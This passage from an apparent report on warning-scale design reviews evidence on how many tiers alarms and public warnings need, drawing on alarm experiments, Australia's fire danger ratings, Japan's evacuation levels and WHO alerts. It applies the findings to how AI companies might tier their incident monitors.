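Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this suspicion by comparing the same three kinds of alarm with a new single-tier alarm, whose threshold was set at the earlier boundary between yellow and amber. About 69 per cent of this new alarm's alerts were real. Based on the table above, such an alarm misses about seven of the 30 faults, while the lenient single-tier alarm misses one.

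Even so, students with the stricter alarm missed the fewest faults of the four groups. They answered it consistently, which more than made up for the faults it never flagged. Most students with the lenient single-tier alarm answered some alerts and ignored others. Students also collapsed tiers in the three-tier group, where 10 of 14 ignored most yellow alerts and half treated amber just like red.

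Zirk and colleagues hesitate to conclude that every alarm should have one strict tier, because few designers will build an alarm that misses dangers by design when they could be held responsible for the result. They call the three-tier alarm a suitable compromise. Their reason has more to do with blame than with performance, but AI companies have a better reason to include a weaker tier. The students' yellow alerts were useless after five seconds, whereas a weak signal at an AI company leaves a record that an automatic check, or a colleague the next morning, can use even if nobody answers it at once.

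There is little evidence that a fourth tier helps. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared alarms with two, three and four tiers in an experiment with 48 participants. People made a higher percentage of correct decisions with three or four tiers than with two, but three and four did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that four stages, or three tiers, were best. An experiment of this size could easily miss a small benefit from a fourth tier, but the result gives designers no reason to add one.

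Even the evidence for a third tier is mixed. Three tiers outperformed two in the experiments by Wiczorek and colleagues and by Balaud and Manzey, but Zirk and colleagues found no significant difference between two and three tiers in how well people separated real from false alerts.

### When operators can see the danger for themselves

The Berlin students with one, two or three tiers had no evidence besides the alarm. Pilots usually have other evidence, and for them the advantage of a second tier disappeared. Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small map of nearby aircraft. An alert warned them when another plane was likely to come too close. In the single-tier version, the map's border turned red or a voice said "conflict conflict". The two-tier version added an amber border, or the words "traffic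 traffic", for planes that would pass just inside or just outside the limit for "too close".

The researchers expected pilots to interrupt their steering only for the serious alerts, but found no general benefit. In the first experiment, steering errors were about 7 per cent larger with two tiers. Pilots responded faster with two tiers when steering was easy, and more slowly when it was hard. In the second experiment, hard steering combined with two tiers made pilots less accurate at recognising conflicts.

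One likely reason is that the pilots could look at the map, so they used the alert mainly as a cue to look. The middle tier also meant something different. A yellow alert in Berlin was probably nothing, while an amber alert in the cockpit was a borderline case that needed the most careful judgement. Pilots who obeyed it had to look away from their steering for longer.

A check option had a similar effect in the Berlin experiment with the 99 and 31 per cent response rates, where some participants could open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. These participants made equally few wrong decisions with one tier and two. Two tiers still helped them get more of their other work done, because they checked most yellow alerts but acted on most red ones without checking. For operators who can verify an alert quickly, a second tier may therefore save time without improving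 safety.

Wickens and Colcombe also found that pilots did better with a more lenient threshold, which seems to contradict the Berlin result. In their second experiment, the alarm produced four false alarms for every miss, and pilots steered better and recognised conflicts much more accurately than pilots in the first experiment, where false alarms and misses were equally common. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the improvement. But even the lenient alert was correct about 70 per cent of the time, much like the strict alarm in Berlin, so pilots had little reason to stop believing it. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that a low threshold would work as well where the danger is rare and most alerts are false. Adding a tier may not help in that case either. In four dissertation experiments on the same kind of cockpit display, Colcombe found that a second alert level did not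 make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

### Differences between students and AI operators

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI is that real emergencies are rare. In the Berlin experiments that compared numbers of tiers, 30 per cent of containers were faulty. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well under 1 per cent of cases contain what the staff are looking for, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, and real AI emergencies should be rarer still.

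Adding a tier sorts the existing evidence without improving it. Suppose engineers add a red tier with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent to the monitor with 5,085 alerts. Under the standard bell-curve model of alarms, red would catch about 44 of the 100 dangerous actions and produce about 100 false alarms. Only 30 per cent of red alerts would be real, a smaller share than for the single-tier alarm that students answered about half the time. The yellow tier would contain another 46 of the 100 dangerous actions, but fewer than one in 100 of its more than 4,900 alerts would be real, so operators would soon learn to ignore it.

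People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even when they are looking for them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. An operator who reads an agent's log after an alert is doing a similar search. Checking an alert is therefore less reliable than it may seem, especially after several days of only false alerts.

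The researchers had also told the students how far to trust each colour. Few AI operators will have that information. Even if a company can estimate it from its routine alerts, the estimates may change whenever a new model behaves differently from the last.

Students and professional operators also differ in stakes and experience. Each mistake cost a Berlin student four cents. Professionals who fear a disaster might respond to the lower-tier alarms that students ignored, or they might become just as selective after a month of false alarms. Ragsdale and colleagues acknowledge that trained nuclear operators may make decisions quite differently from students.

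AI operators will probably benefit from having more time. The students had five seconds, while someone responding to an AI alert will often have several minutes and a log to read. In later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people ignored far fewer alarms once they could check whether an alarm was real, even when checking took more effort, although a heavier workload did change how they responded. Giving on-call staff enough time to investigate may therefore help more than adding another tier. But if an agent can do its damage within seconds, the operator will have as little time as the students did.

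The Berlin students also had only one action available, the repair button, however many tiers the alarm had. This partly explains why they reduced the tiers to "act" and "ignore". AI operators have intermediate actions, such as restricting an agent's access while somebody reads its log. These experiments can't show whether people would respond differently to three tiers if each had its own action. An AI company could test this in its own drills by mixing false alerts with staged real ones and recording which action operators take at each tier.

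## How Australia reduced six fire danger ratings to four

In 2018, when Australia had six fire danger ratings, researchers found that people who saw the ratings on roadside signs tended to reduce them to a choice between acting and ignoring. Fire agencies replaced the six ratings with four in 2022. The research gives good reasons to merge levels that call for the same action, but it is much weaker evidence that four is the right number. Nobody has yet shown that the new scale changed what people do.

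### A firefighters' scale with a new top level

The old ratings began as a guide to how hard a fire would be to put out. In *Introduction to the Australian Fire Danger Rating System*, Hollis, Matthews and Fox-Hughes trace them to a scale that the fire researcher A.G. McArthur published in 1958 after studying 89 experimental fires. Its six points were Nil (for fires that would not spread), Low, Moderate, High, Very High and Extreme. A later version ran from 1 to 100, where 100 stood for a hypothetical worst summer day of 35°C, 10 per cent humidity and a mean wind of 45 kilometres an hour. Fire managers worked out the index on a slide rule and used it to judge whether an ordinary crew could control a fire or would need heavy machinery. Over time, agencies also began using the ratings to declare fire bans and tell the public when to prepare.

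In February 2009, the Black Saturday fires in Victoria killed 173 people. A national taskforce revised the ratings that year because fire managers saw that the old system no longer matched the growing danger. It added a level above Extreme, which Victoria called Code Red and other states called Catastrophic, and raised the index values for the existing ratings. According to *Ten years after the Black Saturday fires, what have we learnt*, official messages also began to put more emphasis on leaving early as the safest response.

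By 2018, the six levels were Low-Moderate, High, Very High, Severe, Extreme and Catastrophic. McArthur's scale had separate Low and Moderate levels and no Severe or Catastrophic, though Hollis and colleagues name only Catastrophic as an addition. Kington and Beitz write in *Improving the scientific accuracy behind fire danger ratings* that the 2009 changes met a need at the time but stretched the old system beyond its original purpose.

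The new top level did not reliably make people leave. *Trust but Verify* (Jones, 2024), an Australian National University thesis, cites a 2010 survey in which two-thirds of respondents had disregarded a Catastrophic rating and stayed at home or on their property.

### What people knew about the six levels

The South Australian Country Fire Service led the research for the redesign and hired the consultancy Metrix to carry it out. Kington's *Social Research Summary* sets out the results. In September 2018, Metrix surveyed 5,430 people online and weighted their answers to match the population by age and gender. In October and November, it held 48 focus groups around the country with 340 participants in total. A second online survey of 5,408 people followed in May and June 2019.

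When Metrix showed people in Victoria the fire danger ratings, 93 per cent recognised them, but far fewer could pick out the correct action for a given level from a list (*National Fire Danger Rating and Multi Hazard Warning System Social Research*, 2019).

| Rating | Knew the correct action, Australia | Knew the correct action, Victoria |
|---|---|---|
| Low-Moderate to High | 56% | 46% |
| Very High to Severe | 24% | 20% |
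| Extreme | 33% | 24% |
| Catastrophic or Code Red | 72% | 77% |

People knew the two ends of the scale much better than the middle, perhaps partly because the ends are easy to guess. Someone who has never read the official advice might still suppose that a low rating means doing very little and that the highest means getting out. But people can't guess how Very High differs from Severe, so they have to learn what the middle ratings mean, and most Australians hadn't.

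Victoria's results suggest that a prominent top level can make this worse. Victorians were more likely than other Australians to understand what the ratings were for and to use them in planning their summer days, yet they knew less about every level below the top one. One cause may have been the sign, which had a gap between Code Red and the rest of the dial. More than half of the focus-group participants took the gap to mean that they only had to act at Code Red. Participants in Victoria suggested joining Code Red to the other levels, because the separation made those levels look less dangerous. Setting the highest tier of an AI scale apart, perhaps as a black level for loss of control, would carry the same risk.

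Many people also misunderstood what the ratings measured. In the first survey, 52 per cent thought the rating predicted how likely a fire was, and only 39 per cent knew that it described how dangerous a fire would be if one started. Many focus-group participants believed that the highest level meant a fire was already burning, for which agencies have separate warnings such as "Watch and Act". People who expect a fire on an Extreme day may stop believing the ratings after several such days pass without one.

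Only 37 per cent of people said they used the ratings to plan their days in summer, and 34 per cent had ever taken action because of one. The number of levels was one reason, but so were problems with the signs, which fewer levels would not fix. Some participants had seen signs that stayed on the same rating for weeks while the weather changed, or suspected that somebody had tampered with them. One from the Northern Territory said the local signs had faded until "the red is pink".

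### Merging levels that share an action

In the focus groups, small teams of participants designed a better scale from a supply of colours, shapes and words. Some of those who knew the existing system started with five or six levels. When they tried to say what people should do at each level, they couldn't tell some of the actions apart, and almost all of them cut their designs to three or four levels. They would accept more than four only if every level had its own clear action. "People want to know if they can do something or not," said a participant in Dungog, New South Wales.

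These participants concluded that each tier needs its own action, without estimating any costs. A minority wanted to keep five or six levels, which also fits this rule because they had more decisions to make than a suburban household. They used the ratings to decide when they could work outdoors or carry out cultural burning, the traditional Indigenous practice of managing land with fire. They were more common in places with larger Indigenous populations and among owners of grazing land.

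More than two-thirds of participants also said they didn't need to do anything at ratings from Low-Moderate to Very High, the lower half of the six-level scale. They thought those ratings were at most a reminder that a fire was possible. Everyone agreed that Severe and Extreme days required some action, but they weren't sure what.

The first survey suggests that this belief is a tendency rather than a firm rule. Metrix asked people who had ever acted on a rating about the last time they did so. Of all respondents, 14 per cent named a rating of Very High or lower, and 19 per cent named Severe or higher. Some people therefore do act on ratings in the lower half of the scale, but low ratings are much more common than Severe ones, so people have had far more chances to act on them.

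If people do wait for the halfway point before acting, every level added at the top moves that point upwards. The middle level was High on McArthur's scale without Nil, but the midpoint of the six-level scale of 2018 lay between Very High and Severe. Nobody has tested whether the 2009 change made households wait longer, but the possibility is worth considering when someone proposes another tier for an even worse AI catastrophe. Ministers, customers and the public may well judge a level by its position on the dial, though trained operators with a written procedure for each tier are less likely to.

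The belief in a midpoint was also the main argument for four levels over three. Slightly under half of participants preferred three levels, which reminded them of traffic lights and were easy enough for even small children to learn. More than half preferred four. They reasoned that people using a three-level scale would wait for the third level before acting, because only it is clearly past halfway, and that adding a fourth level would get them to act earlier.

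This argument depends on where the thresholds are. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100 and all levels are equally wide. The third of three levels starts at 67 and the third of four starts at 50, so people who wait for the third level will act sooner with four. But if a designer merges the top two of the four levels, the third level still starts at 50, and people will act just as early with three. A designer can therefore get earlier action by lowering a threshold, without adding a level. The fourth level does add a separate instruction for the worst days, and in a bushfire it is worth having a separate instruction to leave.

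### A survey that could not choose the number

The second survey is the largest piece of evidence for the new design, but it cannot show that people wanted four levels. A steering group of fire and emergency officials had already settled on four, because they needed to include a level outside the ordinary scale and wanted to respect the outcomes of the Royal Commission into the 2009 fires. Respondents chose between a semicircle, a triangle and a rectangle, all with four stages, and 63 per cent picked the semicircle. Kington nevertheless lists four levels first among the features that the research "strongly showed" the community preferred.

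The case for four levels therefore rests on the focus groups, which averaged seven people each and were fairly evenly divided between three levels and four. The groups are better evidence against six levels, because participants across the country complained that six were too many to remember. The first survey had also shown that people knew little about the middle levels.

The focus groups and the second survey also measured people's opinions about design rather than their responses to it. Metrix asked people which words, colours and messages would be most effective in getting them to act. They may be wrong about that, and they answered after reading an explanation of the ratings that a driver passing a sign would not have. The researchers didn't show the old and new scales to separate groups and ask both what they should do on a High day. Answers to that question had shown the weakness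 of the six levels, so asking it again would have been a fair way to test the new scale.

Respondents' preferences for names were less clear than the summary suggests. For the first three levels, 59 per cent preferred "Low, Moderate, High" to the only alternative, "Low, High, Very High". For the top level, respondents ranked their three favourite names from a list of nine. Extreme was in the top three for 65 per cent of respondents, ahead of Severe with 51 per cent and Catastrophic with 50 per cent, so the researchers recommended Extreme. Catastrophic was divisive, but it had the most first choices, with 28 per cent against 23 per cent for Extreme. In the focus groups, a significant number of participants thought that many people would not understand the word, and some found it too long to read from a moving car.

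Kington describes the research as one input into a design that still needed work. The project team also took the proposal to 181 people from 90 agencies and industry bodies, who endorsed it in principle.

### Stronger names for the same instructions

The scale that the agencies launched on 1 September 2022 kept the four levels and, with small changes, the four calls to action. But it gave each call to action a label one step more severe than in the community's design.

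| Community's preferred design, 2019 | Scale adopted in 2022 |
|---|---|
| No level below Low | No rating |
| Low: Prepare so you know what to do if a fire starts | Moderate: Plan and prepare |
| Moderate: Be ready to act | High: Be ready to act |
| High: Take action | Extreme: Take action now to protect life and property |
| Extreme: Leave high risk area | Catastrophic: For your survival, leave bushfire risk areas |

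*The Australian Fire Danger Rating System (AFDRS)* (2022), a fact sheet from Western Australia's fire and emergency department (DFES), says the number of levels was reduced because many people thought there were too many, and focus groups had asked for fewer, with simple words and a message for each. Jason Heffernan, chief officer of Victoria's Country Fire Authority (CFA), said in a statement published by VicEmergency that the change aimed to help people better understand what to do at each level.

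Neither explanation accounts for the switch from the preferred names. The steering group probably chose Catastrophic because it wanted a level outside the ordinary scale, and Catastrophic had served as that level since 2009. "No rating" now covers quiet days, so the lowest rating could be reserved for days that call for some preparation. Moderate suits those days better than Low, which could suggest that no preparation is needed.

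The number of possible states on a fire danger sign fell only from six to five, because the old count of six ratings included the quietest days and the new count of four does not. If Low-Moderate was in effect the old normal state, Australia went from five tiers above normal to four.

People also had to unlearn the old meanings. High used to be the second of six levels and is now the second of four. Kington and Beitz warn emergency workers that the same name, colour or index number may no longer mean what it used to. The message for Moderate is to plan and prepare, but its colour is green, which every focus group associated with safety. Two years after the launch, a member of a focus group Jones ran in Canberra complained about the gap in meaning between "low" and "high", although Low was no longer a rating.

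The change also took a lot of preparation. Kington lists new laws, procedures, computer systems, training and road signs among the work required, and the new system began more than three years after the second survey. Few people have learned any AI emergency scale so far, so designers can still test several versions and easily discard most of them.

### A fine index beneath the simple scale

Fire managers need more detail than households do, so the redesign gave them the Fire Behaviour Index, which underlies the four public ratings. The index starts at zero and can exceed 100. It combines forecast weather with the amount and type of vegetation, using eight models of how fire spreads through forest, grassland and other landscapes. The research prototype made these calculations for every hour of the day on a grid of squares 1.5 kilometres wide.

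Hollis and colleagues describe up to six categories of fire danger for professionals. In forest, fires in the first category mostly go out by themselves. In the fourth, a fire will become large unless the first attack on it succeeds, and in the sixth, loss of life and property is highly probable. The boundaries mark where crews would change their tactics or the likely damage would change. The professional scale doesn't have to fit on a road sign, and firefighters can use more categories than the public because they have more distinct actions to choose from.

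Two steps turn the index into a public rating. The first produces a single value for each weather district. AFAC's *An Explanation of Fire Weather District Ratings Calculations* describes a 90th percentile method, in which about nine-tenths of the district has an index at or below that value. The rating therefore reflects the worst widespread conditions, but a small part of the district may be in greater danger than the rating shows. The second step compares the district's value with fixed thresholds. According to The Weather Chaser's *Tasmania Fire Danger Ratings*, Moderate starts at 12, High at 24, Extreme at 50 and Catastrophic at 100.

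The public scale discards a lot of information. An index of 50 and an index of 99 both count as Extreme. A small change in the index can also look like a large one. In one June forecast for Tasmania's Central Plateau, the index went from 11 to 12 and then down to 10 over three days, so the public rating went from nothing to Moderate and back. A fire manager looking at the index would see that the danger had hardly changed. Tasmania Fire Service's *Fire Danger Rating System Explained* points out that people who look at the index can tell when a day is close to the edge of a level.

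This arrangement solves part of the problem of giving different audiences different scales. Households and fire managers get different amounts of detail, but a fixed formula links the two scales, so nobody has to translate between them under pressure. An AI company could do something similar by giving its engineers the full scores from its monitors and its executives a few tiers calculated from them, but it would first need scores reliable enough to use this way.

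A single index can also have different thresholds for different audiences. For example, an AI company could have its operators act at a lower score than the one that triggers a public alarm.

### Evaluations since 2022

None of the evaluations since the launch shows that having fewer levels improved people's understanding or behaviour. Several measure something close to it.

AFAC's review of the first season, completed in June 2023, made 18 recommendations, some about the parts of the system that the public sees. The review drew on consultations across the country, which can reveal problems but can't show how many households acted differently. In a statewide survey by the Tasmanian fire service that year, 84 per cent of respondents reported a high level of trust in the new system. Trust helps, but people can trust a rating and still wrongly think that it predicts how likely a fire is.

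Jones's 2024 survey comes closest to a test of understanding. Of 136 people on the western edge of Canberra, 62 per cent knew that the ratings described how dangerous a fire would be, and 33 per cent still thought that they predicted how likely one was. The national figures in 2018 were 39 and 52 per cent. The difference is large, but it is weak evidence that understanding improved. Jones recruited respondents through flyers and online notices, so people interested in bushfires were probably more likely to reply. Fire had also destroyed about 500 homes in the Canberra area in 2003, and residents there may already have understood the ratings better than other Australians. Jones didn't ask respondents what to do at each level, which was the main thing the redesign was supposed to improve.

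Jones also held a discussion with six residents. They agreed the new system was simpler, but some still had trouble with the levels. One described having to stop and think, "now what did it mean?", and another said nobody had ever told them.

The hardest test of the new top level came on 9 January 2026, when conditions in many parts of Victoria were catastrophic. That summer's fires burned about 440,000 hectares, close to the area burned in the 2009 Black Saturday fires, and destroyed 451 homes. One person died, compared with 173 in 2009. *The 2026 summer fires across Victoria* (Parliament of Victoria, 2026) credits the low death toll partly to years of "leave early" messages and says the state's emergency app probably helped. It does not credit the cut from six ratings to four, and it reports gaps in people's knowledge of how to respond to official messages.

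Other evidence suggests that many Victorians still wait for a fire before they leave. In a post-season CFA survey reported by Southern Riverina News, 88 per cent of respondents agreed that leaving early was the safest option, but 81 per cent said they would not go until a fire was threatening, and 77 per cent expected the emergency services to tell them when to leave. They seem to be waiting for a warning about a particular fire, although the instruction on a Catastrophic day is to leave on the forecast alone, before there is any fire.

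Hovart, Morrison and colleagues found similar behaviour when they interviewed 28 residents of a Victorian community after a 2024 bushfire (*Compliance with preparedness and early evacuation guidelines*, 2026). The residents had prepared thoroughly and took official warnings seriously, but they did not leave early as the guidelines advised. They combined the warnings with other information and decided for themselves. If people treat a rating as one piece of evidence among several, a clearer scale may improve their decisions without making them more likely to follow official advice.

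It would now be difficult to isolate the effect of the number of levels, even with a good national survey, because the agencies also introduced new names, colours, calls to action and forecasts on the same day. In a trial during the 2017–18 fire season, a prototype of the new system rated fire danger correctly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the old system. If Australians do respond better today, the reason may be clearer instructions or more accurate ratings.

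Researchers could still test the effect of the number of levels by randomly assigning people to see a scale with three, four or six levels, all worded in the same style, and asking what they would do on a given day. Repeating the 2018 question about the correct action for each level would also show whether the middle of the scale is still its weakest part. Anyone designing an AI scale could run the same experiment with officials and on-call staff before choosing the number of levels.

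## Whether intermediate tiers delay action

Critics of intermediate tiers say that people who get a middle-level warning wait for the next one. How much harm this does depends on where the extra tier sits. Suppose a town issues a single flood warning, "leave", when the river reaches 4 metres. If it adds a "get ready" tier at 3 metres, a household that waits for the next warning will still leave at 4 metres. If it instead adds a "leave immediately" tier at 5 metres, the old warning becomes an intermediate tier, and a household that waits for the top one will not leave until the river reaches 5 metres. The criticism is therefore serious when people should take the main protective step at the middle tier, and much weaker when they only need to prepare.

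Japan merged two evacuation notices in 2021 because residents were waiting for the more urgent one. The evidence from Australia is mixed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments waited even after the World Health Organization issued its highest formal alert.

### Three reasons for waiting

Better wording can prevent delay if people wait because they don't understand the instruction, but not if they wait because they expect a higher warning to come in time or because a middle option feels safer than an extreme one.

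Expecting a higher warning is sometimes sensible. Let C be the cost of leaving home and L the loss if disaster strikes a household that has stayed. Let q be the probability that the danger gets worse, and s the probability that, if it does, the higher warning comes early enough for the household to escape. Leaving now costs C. Waiting costs, on average,

q[sC + (1 − s)L].

Suppose leaving means a loss of 1 unit, being caught by the danger means a loss of 100, and the danger has a 20 per cent chance of getting worse. Waiting then has the lower expected loss only if s, the chance that a later warning would arrive in time to leave, is above about 96 per cent. Few warning services could promise that. *Multi Hazard Warnings* (2019), a national report from the same Australian research as the fire rating redesign, describes focus groups in which more than half of those who had received official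 warnings felt the warnings had come at the wrong time. A resident of Kununurra, in Western Australia, recalled getting one at least two hours after the whole town had seen the smoke.

The evidence that people prefer middle options comes mostly from studies of shopping. In 1992, the psychologists Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240, and the choices split evenly. When the researchers added a third camera at about $470, 57 per cent chose the middle one and 22 per cent the cheapest. Psychologists call this the compromise effect.

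Residents don't choose which warning they get, so the compromise effect matters more for the official who declares a tier or the operator who picks a response from a list. Putting "shut down everything" on the list may make "restrict access" look like the reasonable choice, even when the evidence justifies a shutdown.

Another 1992 experiment, by Tversky and Eldar Shafir, is closer to what happens at a middle tier. They asked people to imagine a one-day sale on a popular CD player. About a third said they would wait and learn more about the models. When the shop also had a second attractive player on sale, nearly half said they would wait. A warning that could mean either "watch" or "act" may also make people more likely to put off a decision, although a shopper who waits risks only missing a bargain.

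### "Watch and Act"

Australia's bushfire warnings use a three-tier event scale: Advice, Watch and Act, and Emergency Warning. In the 2018 focus groups, people remembered the name Watch and Act best but also found it the most confusing. More than two-thirds of participants were unsure whether to monitor the news or start preparing. The royal commission on the 2019–20 bushfires heard the same complaint. According to The New Daily (2020), the commission asked in its interim report whether the name could mean "wait and see" or "act now".

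Agencies still explain the tier in different ways. Heffernan's slides on the federal emergency agency's website, *Warnings and Community Messaging* (2024), explain it as "Act now to protect yourself and your family". *Emergency warnings and alerts*, a web page for residents by Fraser Coast Regional Council in Queensland, says only that "action may be needed". A household that follows the council's explanation could reasonably stay put.

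Even so, the name does not seem to have reduced people's knowledge much. The 2018 national survey also asked people which action each warning required.

| Who chose the correct action | Advice | Watch and Act | Emergency Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Australians | 56% | 53% | 57% |
| People with experience of a bushfire | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| New South Wales | 58% | 54% | 69% |
| Victoria | 56% | 43% | 46% |

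Nationally, the middle tier scored only three or four points below the others. The New South Wales report from the same research is the strongest evidence of a problem with the middle tier, which scored 15 points below the top one there. In Victoria, people knew the top tier almost as poorly as the middle one. The low scores probably have more to do with unfamiliarity than with a tier being in the middle, since only 44 per cent of Australians recognised the bushfire warnings when they saw them.

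Flood warnings suggest that a firmer name would not have solved the problem. In South Australia, where the middle flood tier was called "Act Now", 36 per cent of residents identified the right response, compared with 39 per cent in Tasmania, where it was called "Flood Watch and Act". The two states have different floods and residents, so the comparison is rough. But "Act Now" has an obvious weakness, since it doesn't specify what to do.

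"Act Now" was also the only alternative to "Watch and Act" when officials made their final choice. In 2019, the state report on Victoria had warned that keeping "Watch and Act" put the community's understanding at risk. But no other name had a clear lead, and the most popular candidate for the middle tier had only 19 per cent support. The researchers therefore held a run-off in 2020 with 5,407 people. According to *Using community voice to build a new national warnings system for Australia*, 65 per cent preferred "Watch and Act" and 35 per cent "Act Now".

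Respondents were most likely to prefer the old name when the danger was easing. For a bushfire, 74 per cent preferred it when the warning had been lowered from a higher level, compared with 62 per cent when the danger was rising. For a rising cyclone threat, only 53 per cent preferred it, against 47 per cent for the alternative. The preference for the old name was therefore weakest when delay would be most dangerous. Like the fire rating surveys, this one measured people's preferences rather than how they respond to warnings.

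Officials defended the name by saying that it would no longer appear alone. Under the new system, a heading might read "Watch and Act – Prepare to leave". One official told The New Daily (2020) that the term worked well "when it's got that action statement applied to it". In the 2020 survey, about two-thirds of respondents said such a statement would make them more likely to act, and fewer than 2 per cent said less likely. The idea is sound because the name then only has to show the level of danger, and the statement gives the instruction.

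Australia still uses the name in 2026. A federal review of the system's use in Queensland in 2024, the *After Action Review of Australian Warning System implementation in Queensland*, gathered 307 observations and made the timing and sequence of warnings one of its five main themes. Dootson (2025) describes a national research programme that includes a review of the whole warning system. Dootson (2026) reports that the programme's researchers were still doing fieldwork in June 2026 and would then test designs experimentally in a national survey.

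### Understanding a warning and still waiting

Western Australia's cyclone alerts are better evidence that people wait for the top tier, because residents understood the middle tier almost as well as the top one. The three alerts were Blue, Yellow and Red. In the 2018 survey, 52 per cent of the state's residents knew the right action for Blue, 63 per cent for Yellow and 64 per cent for Red. But the focus groups said that nobody would do anything at Blue, about a third of people would start buying food at Yellow, and everyone would prepare at Red.

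These groups were small, and nobody had observed the habits their members described. But if the accounts are accurate, clearer wording would have changed little, because most people who waited at Yellow probably knew what it meant. They seem to have expected to have enough time to act after Red. The Berlin students similarly ignored most yellow alerts after being told how often the alerts were real.

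People in Queensland said they didn't prepare for a cyclone until it reached Category 3, the middle of a five-point scale. People similarly waited for the midpoint of the old fire ratings before acting. Waiting for Category 3 may be reasonable, because the categories measure a cyclone's strength and somebody in a solid house may have good reason to ignore a weak one. Waiting during a Yellow alert is harder to defend if the alert means that the danger is getting closer.

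### Japan's evacuation advisory and order

Japan has the clearest case of a government removing a warning step because people waited for the next one. Its scale for floods, landslides and storm surges has five levels. Until 2021, Level 4 contained both an evacuation advisory ("recommendation" in official translations) and a more urgent evacuation order ("instruction"). Residents were supposed to leave at the advisory.

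In the Cabinet Office's table of answers from mayors, one municipality said it issued the advisory when a river was expected to reach the flood danger mark, and the order once the river had passed it. A family that waited for the order would leave with the water already above that mark.

After Typhoon Hagibis in October 2019, a government working group looked into why so many people had evacuated late or not at all. For its residents' survey (2020), the Cabinet Office questioned 3,078 people online, all in municipalities where the typhoon had killed or injured someone. The Cabinet Office's *Act for Partial Amendment of the Basic Act on Disaster Management*, an official account of the reform, reports that only about a quarter of respondents said the evacuation advisory was the time to leave. Many thought it meant they should start preparing, or that leaving was still voluntary. Officials concluded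 that residents were "waiting for instructions".

The Cabinet Office's final report on evacuation information (2020) adds that fewer than 20 per cent of residents correctly understood both "advisory" and "order", and that about 70 per cent of municipalities thought having both at Level 4 was confusing. Some mayors argued against the advisory because two notices seemed to give two different times to leave, and because people might feel free to stay put during an advisory if they knew there was also an order.

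The surveys can't show how much of the delay came from people who thought an advisory meant "prepare" and how much from people who understood it but believed they had time to wait for a later warning. The reform dealt with both problems by giving municipalities a single evacuation order from 20 May 2021, to be issued when they would previously have issued the advisory.

The reform is weak evidence against intermediate tiers in general, because Japan kept one directly below the evacuation order. According to the Cabinet Office's *Evacuation Action Countermeasures for Residents*, Japan renamed that tier, Level 3, to make clear that elderly people and others who need more time should leave then. It also redefined Level 5, the top tier, as an instruction to find the safest place nearby when it is too late to reach a shelter, so people who wait for Level 5 have missed the chance to evacuate. The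 reform merged two notices that asked for the same action, and Australian focus groups also wanted to remove tiers that duplicated another tier's action.

Some municipalities wanted to keep two stages. One of them, which explained its river criteria, argued that officials need successive messages to convey that a danger is becoming more urgent. Another municipality supported treating the two notices alike but worried that very frequent calls to leave would dull people's sense of danger. Merging the notices makes that problem harder to avoid, because officials now issue the order on the weaker evidence that used to justify an advisory, so more orders will turn out to be unnecessary.

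It is hard to tell whether more people now leave in time. Heavy rain from July 2021 caused floods and a deadly debris flow within weeks of the change. The Cabinet Office's *Study Group on Evacuation Concerning the Series of Heavy Rain Disasters* reports that the government set up another inquiry into evacuation. One bad season is weak evidence about the reform, because the number of people who evacuate depends heavily on the storm, the time of day and the place.

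Awareness of the reform is easier to measure than its effect. In Wakayama City's survey on official evacuation information, 43.6 per cent of respondents knew that the order had replaced the advisory, 26.1 per cent had heard of the change but didn't know the details, and 29.4 per cent didn't know about it. People in their seventies were the best informed, while more than 40 per cent of those under 50 didn't know about the change. A household that never learned the difference between the notices might still respond correctly to an order, so these figures don't measure whether the reform worked.

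Some people delay leaving even after an evacuation order. After floods in 2018, Okayama Prefecture asked 2,310 affected residents what they had done once an order was in force, and the most common answer was looking for information on television. Nogami (2022), in *Factors Affecting Behaviors that Precede Evacuation*, studied such behaviour using an imaginary rainstorm. The results suggest that people may check the warning and attend to their families before leaving, whatever their circumstances. If so, some delay will remain however many tiers a scale has, and officials have to allow for it when they set the threshold.

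In 2026, Japan made the names of its weather warnings match the evacuation levels. Until then, Level 4 information had a different kind of name for each hazard. YOLO Japan, a website for foreign residents, lists "Sediment Disaster Alert Information" for landslides and "Flood Danger Information" for rivers. For storm surges, it was "Storm Surge Emergency Warning", although an emergency warning for heavy rain corresponded to Level 5. Since 28 May, all have been called "danger warnings", with the number 4 in the name.

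The new danger warning sits between the ordinary warning and the emergency warning. The Nation's *Japan to improve weather warning system* explains that it leads to an evacuation order for all residents, while an ordinary warning leads to the evacuation of elderly and vulnerable people. Unlike the intermediate notice Japan removed five years earlier, the danger warning has its own distinct action.

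### The debate on an intermediate health alert

The World Health Organization (WHO) had only one formal emergency tier for most of the past two decades. Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general either declared a "public health emergency of international concern" or did not. In 2015, a panel that reviewed the WHO's slow response to Ebola in West Africa recommended an intermediate level that would involve other countries earlier.

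The WHO's expert committee on the new coronavirus raised the idea again in January 2020, when it could not agree whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It called the yes-or-no choice restrictive and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The WHO declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January. With an intermediate alert, laboratories and hospitals could have used that week to prepare while the experts waited for better evidence.

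The main argument against an intermediate alert is that governments might treat it as permission to wait for the full declaration. Countries would also have another threshold to dispute. An alert meant as a precaution could still lead to travel bans, which would give the affected country a reason to report its next outbreak late.

Many governments chose to wait and see after the declaration, which weakens the idea that a single tier prevents waiting. The independent panel that later reviewed the pandemic called February 2020 a lost month for this reason. Some governments acted decisively only after the WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. They had in effect treated the word "pandemic" as a higher tier, although the formal scale had no such tier and the word had no legal force under the regulations at the time.

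In 2021, a committee reviewing the regulations proposed a notice for events that fell short of an emergency but still needed a rapid response. The notice would have listed the actions that countries should take, which addresses part of the objection that intermediate tiers encourage waiting. Later drafts of the amendments included an "early action alert" below the emergency declaration, but negotiators dropped it.

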